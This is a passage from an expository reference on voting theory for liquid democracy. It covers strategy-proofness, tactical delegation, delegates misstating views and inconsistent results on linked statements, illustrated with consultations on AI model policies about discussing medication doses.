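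The general result follows from the one for rankings. Suppose that, for every ranking they might hold, everyone had an action that was best whatever others did. The organiser could then ask for rankings and carry out the best action for each person. Nobody could gain by reporting a false ranking, because this could only replace their best action with another one. Every result would remain possible, since if everyone put the same result first, their best actions would have to produce it. This voting rule would therefore be strategy-proof, so it would have to be a dictatorship. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), the theorem transformed voting theory partly because its proofs treated voting rules as games in this way.

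### With two options, a direct vote is never worse

The case with only two options is different. Suppose seven people vote on the malfunction-reporting rule, and the organiser drops any vote whose chain of proxies doesn't end with someone who casts a vote. Freya wants yes to win. Erik has named Leo as his proxy, and Leo has named Freya. Of the other four, two vote yes and two vote no.

| Freya's choice | Yes | No |
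|---|---|---|
| Votes yes | 5 | 2 |
| Names someone who votes yes | 5 | 2 |
| Names Erik or Leo, or hands in nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Names someone who votes no, or votes no | 2 | 5 |

Voting yes is at least as good for Freya as anything else she can do. The same is true in every proxy vote with two options, one delegate each and majority rule. To prove it, fix what everyone else submits, and let *k* be the number of votes that pass through Freya, including her own. She cannot change *k* or how the other votes count. If she votes yes, all *k* votes count for yes, so no other choice can produce more yes votes or fewer no votes. Therefore, if yes wins or ties after another choice, it does at least as well when she votes yes.

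The proof works whatever the others submit, so Freya doesn't need to know or guess what they will do. It also allows for default votes, because these too add at most *k* yes votes. For ordinary votes, Grossi derives a companion to May's theorem. With two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats voters alike, treats options alike and is strategy-proof.

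The two-option proof assumes that Freya knows which option is better for her. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) models voters who are unsure. Each voter has an accuracy, which is the probability of voting for the option that suits them. Suppose Freya's accuracy is 60 per cent, Clara's is 90 per cent, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the same option suits both. If Freya delegates to Clara, her vote goes to the option that suits Freya when Clara is right and they share an interest, or when Clara is wrong and they do not. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, so Freya's vote is more likely to serve her if Clara casts it. This is the usual argument for delegation, and the proof does not count against it.

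Backup delegates also undermine the proof, because the votes delegated to a participant can go to different casting voters, as they did when Theo delegated. Kotsialou and Riley, who devised that example, leave open whether someone might do better by delegating than by voting.

For the search methods described earlier, a direct vote is still never worse, but for a different reason. Suppose Freya votes yes and somebody's vote goes to another casting voter. The search must have chosen that route over every route leading to Freya. If she delegates instead, any route through her must continue beyond her, which makes it longer and increases the total of its ranks, so breadth-first search and MinSum still choose the original route. Depth-first search also keeps it, because it finds that route before reaching Freya. So her delegation can only redirect votes that already counted for yes. This argument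 does not cover methods such as Borda branching, which choose all the delegations together.

### Choosing a delegate for tactical reasons

With three options, a participant can gain without submitting a false opinion. Under Harding's definition, a participant manipulates by choice of delegate when they name a different permitted delegate from the one they would otherwise have named and get a result that is better by their own views, while those views and everything the others submit stay the same.

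Suppose seven people vote directly. Three put F first, three put C first, and the seventh, Silas, ranks R first, then C, then F. The organiser counts first choices, and ties go to F. Iris, the eighth participant, is sure only that C is better than F. The agreement rule, which requires a delegate to share all of a participant's settled views, lets her name Silas or anyone else who ranks C above F. She trusts Silas most, but she could also name Clara, who ranks C first, then R, then F.

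| Iris's delegate | F | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silas | 3 | 3 | 2 | F, on the tie-break |
| Clara | 3 | 4 | 1 | C |

Iris gets a better result by naming Clara, although she trusts Silas more and he agrees with everything she has said. An organiser could not tell that her choice was tactical, since only she knows whom she trusts most. It is also debatable whether she has done anything wrong, because she gave her vote to someone who shares her only opinion, and this produced the result that opinion favours.

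By Harding's Theorem 6.1, a participant can manipulate by choice of delegate under the agreement rule only if the underlying voting rule is already open to manipulation in an ordinary vote with the same numbers of participants and options. Iris's case illustrates this. Silas's ballot and Clara's both rank C above F, and a direct voter in Iris's place who sincerely ranked R, C, F would gain by submitting C, R, F instead.

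Suppose two people with no views have delegated to Iris, so she controls three votes that move together. Among the other nine participants, five put F first, three put C first, and Silas puts R first. In the proof, we start with three copies of Silas's ballot and replace them with Clara's one at a time.

| Votes moved to Clara's ballot | F | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | F |
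| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | F |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | F, on the tie-break |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | C |

At the last step, a single ballot changes from R, C, F to C, R, F, and the result changes from F to C. In an ordinary vote with the same other eleven ballots, someone who sincerely ranked R, C, F would gain by making this change. The same reasoning works whenever both delegations lead to a casting voter. All the moving votes start as copies of one ballot, and by the agreement rule that ballot ranks the final winner above the original one. The winner may change several times, but at some step the new winner must be one that the original ballot ranks above the previous winner. The person whose ballot changes at that step could manipulate an ordinary vote.

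The agreement rule is essential here. Suppose Iris were a dictator, so that the option at the top of her final ballot always won. Dictatorship is strategy-proof in an ordinary vote. But if Iris could delegate to anyone and most trusted someone who put F first, naming that person would make F win, and she would gain by naming Clara instead. Under the agreement rule, her delegate must rank C above F, so F could not win.

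Harding's Theorem 6.2 is a partial converse. It covers voting rules for which adding one voter for each possible ranking never changes the result, and with which somebody can gain from an insincere ballot that, like their sincere one, ranks the new winner above the old one. Under the agreement rule, somebody can then also manipulate by choice of delegate in a vote that includes those extra voters.

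Olga's example shows why. Her sincere ballot was F, C, R and her insincere one was C, F, R, and both rank C above R. If six voters join, one for each ranking of the three options, each option gains two first choices and the result stays the same. Suppose Olga submits only the view that C is better than R, and may delegate to either of the two new voters who hold the ballots she was choosing between. If she names the one who votes F, C, R, all three options have three first choices and R wins on the tie-break. If she names the one who votes C, F, R, C wins with four.

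Every scoring rule meets the second requirement, because the six added rankings give each option the same number of points. The converse holds only partly. With two participants, for example, Olga would have no choice of delegate.

Harding thinks the two theorems should reassure supporters of transitive proxy voting, because they challenge the idea that choosing a delegate gives people extra power to manipulate. That seems too optimistic. With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already implies that every rule worth considering is open to manipulation, so Theorem 6.1 seldom excludes anything unless preferences are restricted. The theorems also don't measure how many opportunities for manipulation there are. In the twelve-person vote, F leads C by five to three while Iris's three votes are with Silas. Nobody casting only one ballot could make C win from there, but Iris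 can because two other votes follow hers.

### What a tactical participant needs to know

To see that Clara was the better choice, Iris had to know that F and C were level. Grossi's definition of manipulation likewise assumes that the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot. Grossi calls this assumption unrealistic in general but reasonable for small committees or where good opinion polls exist.

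In an ordinary vote, it may be hard to work out how to use the information. If the rule is to count first choices or use the Borda count, a simple procedure finds an insincere ballot that elects a given option, if there is one. For some other rules, including the single transferable vote, the same problem can be intractable when there are many options. Delegation offers a way round this difficulty because Iris has at most seven people to choose from and can work out the result for each, whatever the voting rule.

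Limiting information is therefore a better defence than choosing a complicated rule. In The Liquid Democracy Journal, LiquidFeedback's developers respond to a suggestion that participants should publish recommendations for others to copy by hand, in place of delegation. They warn that publishing ranked ballots before a poll closes makes tactical voting easier. But people who delegate have good reason to want to know how their delegates will vote. An organiser could mostly meet this need by showing each participant which delegate holds their vote and how that delegate intends to use it, while keeping the running totals secret. Iris would then know that Silas favoured R, but not that her vote would decide between F and C.

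### Games in which people choose representatives

Some game-theoretic studies of how people choose delegates do not examine manipulation of the result. *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau, 2019) presents a model with no options to vote on. Each participant ranks everyone, including themselves, as a possible final delegate, along with abstaining. They may delegate only to their contacts in a network. In an equilibrium, nobody can get a final delegate they like better by changing only their own delegation.

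Three people are enough to make an equilibrium impossible. Suppose Marta would most like Ivan to vote for her, would next prefer to vote herself, and would least like Tomas to represent her. Ivan prefers Tomas, then himself, then Marta, and Tomas prefers Marta, then himself, then Ivan. All three would rather vote than abstain, and each can delegate to either of the others. If two or more of them vote, one would prefer to delegate to another. If only Tomas votes, Marta would rather vote herself, as would Tomas if only Ivan votes and Ivan if only Marta votes. If nobody votes, all three would prefer to vote.

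Escoffier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given group has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. An equilibrium is guaranteed, whatever people's preferences, only if the network is a tree (connected, with no cycles). Even when one exists, people who keep switching to their best available delegate may never reach it.

*Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences* (2018) uses the same notion of equilibrium and builds on a result of Escoffier and colleagues that describes the casting voters in an equilibrium. When anyone may delegate to anyone and everyone prefers voting to abstaining, these casting voters meet two conditions. None of them would rather be represented by another casting voter, and everyone else would rather be represented by at least one of them than vote themselves. No set of casting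 voters chosen from Marta, Ivan and Tomas meets both conditions.

People in these models compete over who represents them. As Harding points out, this is not directly connected to manipulation in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's sense, because the models have no election result to manipulate. Marta's problem would arise even if all three cast the same ballot.

Bloembergen and colleagues include a vote between two options, but their participants want their vote to reflect their own interests as accurately as possible, not to make their own side win. Each participant's utility is this accuracy minus the effort of voting. Suppose two people have the same interests, each has an accuracy of 0.8, and voting takes each of them 0.1 in effort. If both vote, each gets a utility of 0.7. If one votes and the other delegates, the voter gets 0.7 and the delegator gets 0.8. If they delegate to each other, their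 votes form a loop, and each gets 0.5, the value of a coin toss. In equilibrium, exactly one of them votes.

The researchers prove that an equilibrium always exists if, for every pair of people, it is certain whether they share an interest. They also observe that their account of people's aims still works for tactical voters if honest voting is always best under the voting rule, as it is under majority rule with two options.

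By contrast, *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (Bielous and Meir, 2023) studies participants who try to change the result. Everyone has a position on a line and wants the winning position to be close to their own. Proxies vote, each follower delegates to one proxy, and nobody can pass a vote on. The winner is the weighted median, the proxy's position with at most half of all votes to its left and at most half to its right.

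Followers in this model never gain by choosing a proxy other than the nearest one. If everyone names their nearest proxy, the winner is the proxy closest to the median of all participants' positions. A follower to the right of that median could shift it only by delegating as someone on the left would, which would move the result away from them. So manipulation like Iris's no longer works, at least when delegation stops after one step and followers care only about distance.

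But proxies can sometimes gain by misstating their positions. Suppose one proxy is at −1, another is at 1.5, and the only follower is at 0. The follower chooses the nearer proxy, at −1, who wins by two votes to one. If the other proxy claims to be at 0.9, the follower switches and 0.9 wins, which the proxy at 1.5 prefers to −1. Bielous and Meir prove that, when everyone else is honest, some proxy can gain this way exactly when there are proxies on both sides of the median and none on it.

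The false claim does little harm in this example, because the median of the three true positions is 0, and 0.9 is slightly closer to it than −1 is. Bielous and Meir find that, under mild restrictions, a series of such moves by proxies settles on an optimal result. When proxies have only partial information about the followers, the series may settle on a worse result than the group would have reached without delegation, unless the proxies choose cautiously to avoid regret.

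## Misstating views to attract delegations

In Bielous and Meir's example, the proxy at 1.5 gained by claiming to be at 0.9, because the claim attracted a follower. When views lie on a line and everyone votes directly, nobody can gain from a false claim if the organiser chooses the median of the voters' favourite positions. This is the best-known way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it fails when people choose delegates by the views the delegates state.

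### The median in an ordinary vote

Suppose five people have single-peaked preferences over refusing (R), answering with cautions (C) and answering in full (F). Two favour R, one favours C and two favour F. The organiser lines up the favourites as R, R, C, F, F and picks the middle one, C.

The two who favour F want to move the result to the right, but their ballots are already to the right of the median. If one of them claims to favour C, C still wins, and if one claims to favour R, the result is R, which they like least. The same holds in reverse for those who favour R, and the person who favours C already has the best result. In general, people can move the median only by claiming a position on the other side of it, which moves the result further from their favourite.

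The argument depends on single-peaked preferences. Someone who ranked F, R, C would gladly claim to favour R, because they prefer it to C.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median favourite beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) considers rules under which people report only their favourite. It characterises the strategy-proof rules that treat participants alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Each of these rules adds *n* − 1 fixed ballots, known as phantom voters, to the ballots of the *n* participants and takes the median of them all. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) establishes versions of these results for any subset of the line, so they also cover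 a choice among three options.

With five participants and four phantoms, the phantoms' positions determine how many real votes each end of the line needs to win. If neither end has enough, C wins.

| Phantoms | Votes R needs to win | Votes F needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Two at R, two at F (the plain median) | 3 | 3 |
| Three at R, one at F | 2 | 4 |
| Four at R | 1 | 5 |
| Four at C | 5 | 5 |

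A cautious organiser might choose the second rule, under which a model would answer in full only if four of the five people favoured it. All four rules are strategy-proof for the same reason that the plain median is.

### Harding's theorem

When there are three options and at least two participants, no voting rule combined with the agreement rule is strategy-proof if every option can win and nobody is a dictator, even when all preferences are single-peaked (Harding, Theorem 6.3). The agreement rule requires a delegate to share all of a participant's settled views. The manipulators here misstate their views about the options, whereas Iris gained only by her choice of delegate.

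Proxy votes include ordinary votes, so Harding can set aside every rule that someone could already manipulate in an ordinary vote, which leaves the median rules with phantoms. Harding uses an example to show that these can be manipulated too. In a version with five people and the plain median, Nadia ranks F, C, R. The other four know only that C is better than F, they all trust Nadia most, and each has lodged R, C, F as a default vote.

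1. If Nadia votes sincerely, she contradicts the only view the others hold, so they may not delegate to her. They can only name one another, which creates a delegation loop, and their default votes count instead. R wins with four votes out of five.
2. If Nadia submits C, R, F, she agrees with the others about C and F. All four delegate to her, and C wins with five votes.

Nadia prefers C to R, so she gains by lying. With *n* participants, the *n* − 1 default votes for R and one phantom at R are enough to make R the median when she is honest. If there are only two participants, no loop forms, but the other participant has nobody to name and the default vote still counts.

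The proof needs a phantom at one end of the line, so it covers the plain median but not every rule the theorem includes, such as the rule with every phantom at C. Moulin's phantoms also describe only rules that treat participants alike. Rules that give some people more say must be described in terms of winning coalitions. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) links that description to the phantoms. These gaps matter little to an organiser who wants to use the plain median.

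The reliance on default votes is more troubling. Harding suggests that a default vote may be little more than a placeholder, which participants could even fill in at random. If R wins only because four people entered placeholders that favour it, the loop could be the real problem.

### The same failure without a loop

The next example avoids loops and default votes. It and the variations below are this reference's own, not published results.

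Nadia again ranks F, C, R, and Pavel ranks R, C, F. Lucia, Samir and Wanda know only that C is better than F. All three trust Nadia most and Pavel second. The organiser uses the agreement rule and the plain median.

| Nadia's ballot | Delegate of the other three | Final ballots with R, C and F first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, C, R (sincere) | Pavel | 4, 0, 1 | R |
| C, F, R | Nadia | 1, 4, 0 | C |

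If Nadia is sincere, the three must delegate to Pavel, and her least preferred option wins. If she swaps C and F on her ballot, she attracts their votes and C wins. In an ordinary vote with the same final ballots (four for R and one for F), the swap would not have changed the result.

Harding observes that the proof of Theorem 6.3 uses the concentration of votes in "super-voters". But gaining one extra vote can be enough to change the result. Suppose Samir and Wanda are absent. If Nadia is honest, R wins with two votes to F's one, but if she lies, C wins with two votes to R's one. This can also happen in a much larger vote if the other participants are evenly split between R and C.

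Nadia's lie may do no harm. Lucia, Samir and Wanda get a ballot that respects their only settled view, cast by the person they trust most. If they would have favoured C after more thought, C is the true median and the lie has improved the result. If they would have favoured R, the lie has made the result worse.

Bielous and Meir can reach a more definite conclusion because every follower in their model has a position. They prove that repeated misstatements by proxies never move the result further from the true median than it was when all proxies reported honestly, as long as proxies prefer to tell the truth when lying would not serve them better. Nadia's followers have not settled on a favourite, so there is no true median to compare the result with.

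The lie is also risky. Suppose the three had known only that C was better than R. They could then have delegated to Nadia even if she had stated her view sincerely, and her favourite, F, would have won with four votes. If she had claimed to favour C, she would have kept their votes, but C would have won. So she has to know which view they hold. Bielous and Meir likewise find that proxies who know nothing about their followers' positions cannot tell whether any lie would help them.

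### Why the lie works

Nadia gains by lying because others delegate based on what she says, so changing her ballot moves four votes. If the three delegators had left their votes with her whatever she thought, F would have won and she would have had no reason to lie. If they had left their votes with Pavel, R would have won whatever she said.

Once delegations are fixed, a casting voter cannot gain by misstating their view, however many votes they carry. These votes all move together, so the argument for the median applies to them as it does to a single ballot. They can change the result only by crossing to the other side of it, which moves the result further from the casting voter's favourite.

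Dropping the agreement rule would help only if people stayed with delegates who contradicted them. Harding expects people to leave such delegates, and the three would then go to Pavel voluntarily.

### Closing delegations before positions are known

An organiser could close delegations on Monday and collect ballots on Tuesday. Nadia's ballot could then no longer attract or repel delegations, so the median would again be strategy-proof for casting voters.

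The drawback is that people would have to choose a delegate without knowing the delegate's position on the question. The organiser also could not apply the agreement rule, which compares a participant's views with the delegate's. On a platform that puts many questions to the same people, a delegate's past ballots would give some guidance, but Nadia would then have a reason to misstate her views on one question to attract delegations for the next.

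People would also lose the right to take their votes back, and restoring that right would bring back the incentive to misstate views. Suppose the three had delegated to Nadia on Monday and could withdraw on Tuesday after seeing her ballot. If she voted sincerely, they would have reason to withdraw, and R would win if they then voted R, C, F. If she claimed to favour C, they would keep their delegations and C would win.

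Early delegation has another drawback if new information arrives before the vote. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) shows that delegating to whoever is more reliable on average can make the group less accurate than direct voting if a public signal, such as an audit or a misleading report, later changes how reliable different voters are. For example, a delegate might judge correctly 95 per cent of the time after an accurate report and 55 per cent after a misleading one. If both are equally likely, the delegate's average is 75 per cent, which is better than a participant who is always 70 per cent reliable, but the participant is more reliable when the report is misleading.

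### Limiting how many votes a delegate can carry

A limit on how many votes one person may carry reduces the number of votes a lie can move. With five people, Nadia's lie still works under a limit of three. She would carry three votes for C against two for R. If she were sincere, Pavel would carry three votes for R, and R would win. A limit of two could block the lie here, but not in the three-person version, where Nadia needs only Lucia's vote.

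The organiser would also have to decide whose delegations to refuse. Harding describes a proposal by Paul Gölz and colleagues in which participants list several acceptable delegates and a central procedure chooses among them to keep the largest voting weight low. This gives participants less control over who votes for them, and a popular delegate could still ask supporters to name an ally who would cast the same ballot.

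Banning delegation would not entirely remove the temptation to misstate views. If Nadia published a recommendation and the others copied it by hand, she could attract them with the same lie. As The Liquid Democracy Journal points out, manual copying would also put people with little time at a disadvantage, because their votes would count only if they copied a recommendation for every question.

### Keeping ballots secret until the count

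Nadia can still attract delegations by lying on a ballot that other participants cannot see if the organiser's software uses that ballot to check who may delegate to her. Secrecy helps mainly by hiding the others' views and delegations from Nadia.

Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, propose keeping submissions encrypted until the count. Each voter encrypts a ranked list of delegates and a fallback ballot. Committee members each hold shares of the decryption keys, so no small group of them can open a ballot early. At a fixed time the committee releases the shares, and anyone can then decrypt the submissions and recompute the result. Until then, a vote buyer cannot confirm that a voter has obeyed, because the voter can submit again and only the latest submission counts.

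Delegates can still campaign, and nobody can check their claims before the count. Nadia could leave her followers worse off by announcing that she favoured C, attracting the three delegations, and sealing a ballot of F, C, R. F would win with four votes, although her followers knew only that C was better than F. The organiser could apply the agreement rule once the ballots were open and send the followers' votes to Pavel instead. But Nadia would then do better to seal a ballot with C first, as she did when ballots were not sealed.

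Sealing may still keep voters from delegating mostly to a few people who already look popular, which would limit how many votes one lie could affect. In Li and Pournaras's simulations, voting power was more dispersed when delegations were sealed. But they assumed that voters ignore popularity when they cannot see it, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how strongly it influences real delegations.

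Their system gives up lasting secrecy so that everyone can audit the count. Submissions appear under pseudonyms, but after the count, anyone who knows a voter's pseudonym can see how that voter voted.

Complete and permanent secrecy would leave delegates unaccountable. *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) reports on three years of liquid democracy at Google and proposes a "Golden Rule" that people who give away their vote should be able to see what the delegate does with it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, an organiser can comply by making all votes public, making only delegated votes visible, or keeping all votes private and not allowing delegation.

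Making only delegated votes visible seems the best of these for a public consultation, because people who vote only for themselves keep their privacy. Timing matters as much as visibility. If Lucia, Samir and Wanda see Nadia's ballot only after the count, they can refuse to trust her again but cannot change the result. If they see it beforehand and can withdraw, Nadia may still gain by putting C first, but she must cast the ballot she showed them or risk losing their votes. In a single consultation, that protection is probably worth more to them than a strategy-proof rule.

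## Statements that depend on one another

May's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both concern a single choice, whereas a set of principles for an AI model answers many questions at once. If a consultation puts each statement to its own majority vote, every vote has the properties May described, yet the statements that pass may be impossible to follow together. Consider three of them:

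- *p*: The model may discuss medication doses.
- *q*: The model may take a user's word on age.
- *r*: The model may discuss doses with anyone who claims to be an adult.

The organiser stipulates that *r* holds exactly when *p* and *q* both do. Amir accepts all three. Bruno accepts *p* but not *q*, and Chloe accepts *q* but not *p*, so both reject *r*.

| | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | yes | yes | yes |
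| Bruno | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three participants hold consistent views, but the majority accepts *p* and *q* and rejects what follows from them. *Liquid Democracy* (Christoff and Grossi, 2018) gives this as the standard example of an inconsistent majority, known as the discursive dilemma. The example involves no delegation or ties.

The organiser could leave *r* off the ballot and work it out from the votes on *p* and *q*. Then *r* would pass, although two of the three participants oppose it. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a statement needs eight votes out of nine, one participant accepts only *p*, another accepts only *q*, and the other seven accept everything. Then *p* and *q* pass with eight votes each, but *r* fails with seven. Similar examples exist for every threshold from a bare majority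 up to eight. Requiring unanimity does work, because everyone accepts *r* exactly when everyone accepts both *p* and *q*, but it lets a single objector block any permission.

Some sets of statements never cause this trouble. Let *s* be "the model may discuss doses with users under 18", which implies *p*. Everyone who accepts *s* must accept *p*, and everyone who rejects *p* must reject *s*. If *s* passes, *p* therefore has at least as many supporters as *s* and no more opponents, so it passes too. Christoff and Grossi call a set of statements simple if every contradiction comes down to a clash between at most two answers. The first example isn't simple, because yes to *p*, yes to *q* and no to *r* clash only when all three are present. For simple sets, they cite a counterpart of May's theorem, by which majority rule is the only consistent rule that treats participants alike, treats yes and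 no alike and is monotonic, provided nobody abstains.

### What delegation adds

Suppose Daria has no view on any of the three statements and delegates *p* to Amir, *q* to Chloe and *r* to Bruno. Her final ballot reads yes, yes, no, which is the same contradiction that the majority produced, even though each of her delegates is consistent.

Delegation can also create a contradiction that an ordinary majority vote never would. For example, Edith accepts both *p* and *s*, Fritz rejects both, and Gustav names Fritz as his proxy on *p* and Edith as his proxy on *s*.

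| | *p*: may discuss doses | *s*: may discuss doses with under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Edith | yes | yes |
| Fritz | no | no |
| Gustav, through his delegates | no | yes |
| Majority | no | yes |

The model may now discuss doses with children but may not discuss doses at all, which is a contradiction. The argument that this pair of statements would stay consistent assumed that everyone who accepts *s* also accepts *p*, and Gustav's final ballot violates that assumption.

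In Christoff and Grossi's model, each participant answers every statement with yes, no or another participant's name, and a logical formula records how the statements depend on one another. A vote has their "one man–one vote" property if the result depends only on the final ballots. This condition ruled out discounting delegated votes. If every final ballot is also consistent, results about ordinary votes carry over, including the guarantee for simple sets.

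The negative results also hold when people can delegate their votes. One of them covers sets of statements in which answers force one another in long enough chains, as they do when people rank three options by comparing them in pairs. If a rule decides each comparison only from the votes on it, follows the participants when they are unanimous, and never contradicts itself, it must be an oligarchy, in which a fixed group settles a comparison when all its members agree and leaves it open when they don't.

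Christoff and Grossi call it "highly unrealistic" to assume that final ballots are consistent. To keep her ballot consistent, Daria would have to check how Amir, Bruno and Chloe were going to vote and change her delegations whenever their answers clashed.

Christoff and Grossi therefore propose a variant in which participants copy answers instead of handing over votes. Everyone starts with a complete, consistent ballot. In each round, participants look up their delegates' current answers and copy them if the whole set is consistent. Otherwise they keep the ballot they had. If Daria starts with three noes, she cannot copy the inconsistent set yes, yes, no, so she keeps her three noes. The ballots eventually stop changing if, on each statement, all the members of any delegation loop start with the same answer. Two people who delegate to each other on *p* and start with opposite answers would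 swap them forever, and Christoff and Grossi suggest treating such people as abstaining.

The variant keeps individual ballots consistent but has considerable drawbacks. Like default votes, it requires everyone to submit a full ballot. Daria also loses all three delegations, although any two of them would have been compatible. Even if every ballot is consistent, the majority result may be inconsistent, as it was with Amir, Bruno and Chloe before anyone delegated.

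### Delegating one comparison at a time

A ranking is also a set of linked statements. In the medicine example, anyone who puts refusing (R) above answering with cautions (C), and C above answering in full (F), must also put R above F. Brill and Talmon (2018), in *Pairwise Liquid Democracy*, let participants decide some comparisons themselves and name a separate delegate for each of the others. Suppose Holly ranks the options R, C, F and Joel ranks them F, C, R. Katya is sure only that R is better than C, so she names Holly to compare C with F and Joel to compare R with F. Her ballot then puts R above C, C above F and F above R, which leaves it with no top choice.

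An organiser can easily find such cycles by following each comparison to the person who decided it. Delegation loops make this harder because they leave comparisons open. Suppose Laila's settled comparisons put R above C and C above F, Marcus's put F above C and C above R, and each has named the other to compare R with F. Neither ballot contains a cycle yet. To avoid one, Laila needs R above F and Marcus needs F above R, but their delegations require them to agree. Brill and Talmon prove that deciding whether all such open comparisons can be settled consistently is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

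The simplest repair they suggest is to restrict what people may delegate. Participants sort the options into tiers and name one delegate for each tier, who ranks the options within it. If the delegations contain no loops, this always gives a proper ranking, but Katya would first have to decide which tier F belongs in.

The organiser could instead ignore as few delegations as possible. Finding the smallest number is again NP-complete, although Brill and Talmon note that existing solver software can handle it. A more serious objection is that there may be more than one way to ignore the smallest number. For Katya, ignoring either delegation is enough, and the organiser's choice between them decides the vote.

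| Treatment of Katya's cycle | Katya's ballot | Result with Holly and Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delegation to Joel | R, C, F | R wins |
| Ignore the delegation to Holly | F, R, C | F wins |
| Merge the cycle into a tie | R, C and F level | Three-way tie |
| Leave the cycle and use Kemeny's rule | Cyclic | Three-way tie |

Kemeny's rule, in the last row, accepts cyclic ballots. It counts how many comparisons on people's ballots disagree with each possible ranking, and the option at the top of the ranking with the fewest disagreements wins. Merging the cycle into a tie discards the one view Katya holds, so the last repair seems better.

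Brill and Talmon also propose LiquidKemeny, which counts only disagreements with comparisons that people made themselves, so it ignores how many votes a delegate carries. With two options, a yes voter with 100 delegations would lose to two no voters, because overruling one person takes fewer changes than overruling two. They recognise the problem and suggest giving more weight to disagreements with someone who has many delegations. If each disagreement is weighted by that person's voting weight, the result is the ordinary Kemeny rule.

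Jain, Sornat and Talmon, in *Preserving Consistency for Liquid Knapsack Voting*, observe similar inconsistencies in votes on public spending, where the projects a participant approves must fit within a budget. Colley and Grandi, in *Preserving Consistency in Multi-Issue Liquid Democracy*, treat all these cases together. They show that changing as few final votes as possible and ignoring as few delegations as possible are both NP-complete. They propose instead that participants rank their delegations by importance. The organiser accepts the delegated answers in that order and reverses any that would make the ballot inconsistent.

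If Daria cares most about *p*, then *q*, then *r*, her ballot becomes yes, yes, yes. If she cares most about *r*, then *p*, then *q*, it becomes yes, no, no. This method is quick to compute and easy to explain, but the organiser must also decide when to repair the ballots. Suppose Daria has the first order of priorities, while Oscar has the second and delegates all three statements to her. If the organiser repairs each ballot before passing it on, Oscar gets Daria's yes, yes, yes. If the organiser follows every chain of delegation to its end before repairing any ballot, Oscar gets Daria's unrepaired yes, yes, no, which his own priorities change to yes, no, no. He then disagrees with Daria on two of the three statements. Repairing at each step seems better, because people who delegate everything to one person presumably expect to vote as that person does.

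### One delegate or several?

Harding rejects comparison-by-comparison delegation. If Katya would think it irrational to hold a cyclic ranking herself, Harding argues, she should not accept one from her delegates, but should conclude that she misjudged their competence. Ignoring this in a model is, for Harding, "condoning irrationality at a distance". Harding's own model therefore allows each participant at most one proxy.

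The case for several delegates is that different questions call for different knowledge. Brill and Talmon describe a voter who knows which option is best but relies on one specialist to compare the second with the third, and on another to compare the third with the fourth. Daria might likewise trust a pharmacist about doses and a child-safety specialist about age checks, and it would be odd to make her choose between them.

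Harding's inference also seems hasty. Daria's contradictory ballot doesn't show that any of her delegates is incompetent. Amir may be right about *p* and Chloe about *q*, while Bruno rejects *r* only because he disagrees with Chloe about *q*. Daria's mistake was to ask Bruno about *r* when Amir's and Chloe's answers had already settled it. She could have avoided the contradiction by delegating only *p* and *q* and accepting what followed for *r*.

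The problem cannot be avoided in the same way with rankings. If Katya's delegates say that R and F are both better than C, she still needs somebody to compare R with F. But if they say that R beats C and C beats F, it follows that R beats F, and a third opinion can only repeat or contradict that. Katya cannot know in advance which case will arise, so Harding's objection is stronger for rankings.

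### When separate votes are strategy-proof

If three statements are independent of one another, eight different sets of them can pass. When participants can rank these results in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out every strategy-proof vote except a dictatorship. Other strategy-proof votes are possible when preferences are separable, meaning that a participant who thinks adding a statement improves one set thinks it improves every set. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) prove in *Voting by Committees* that, for separable preferences, the strategy-proof rules under which every set can pass are exactly those they call voting by committees. For each statement, the organiser fixes in advance which groups of supporters are enough to pass it, and adding people to such a group must never make it insufficient. The simplest case is a separate majority vote on each statement,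 but an organiser could also require two thirds for *p* and a bare majority for *q*.

Honest voting is best under these rules because a vote on one statement affects only that statement. Suppose Selma submits an insincere ballot and we correct it one answer at a time. Each correction either changes nothing or changes the result on one statement to the side she favours. Because her preferences are separable, she is better off with that change whatever happens to the other statements, so the sincere ballot does at least as well as her original one.

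The argument fails if Selma's view of *p* depends on *q*. The table shows how she rates the four possible results under two versions of her preferences, with *r* left off the ballot.

| What passes | Separable rating | Linked rating |
|---|---|---|
| *p* only | 3 | 3 |
| *p* and *q* | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |
| *q* only | 0 | 1 |

In the separable version, *p* always adds 2 and *q* always takes away 1. In the linked version, Selma wants the model to discuss doses only if it does not take people's word on age. Her favourite result is the same in both versions, so her sincere ballot is yes to *p* and no to *q*.

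Suppose Viktor votes yes to both statements, while Ursula votes no to *p* and yes to *q*. Then *q* passes however Selma votes, and her vote decides *p*. With separable preferences, voting yes to *p* gives her 2 and voting no gives her 0. With linked preferences, voting yes gives her 0 and voting no gives her 1, so she gains by opposing a statement that her favourite result includes.

Voting on *q* first would let Selma respond honestly to the result, but it would give Viktor a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose he likes both statements and cares more about *p*. If he votes for *q*, it passes, Selma then opposes *p*, and *p* fails. If he votes against *q*, it fails, Selma supports *p*, and *p* passes.

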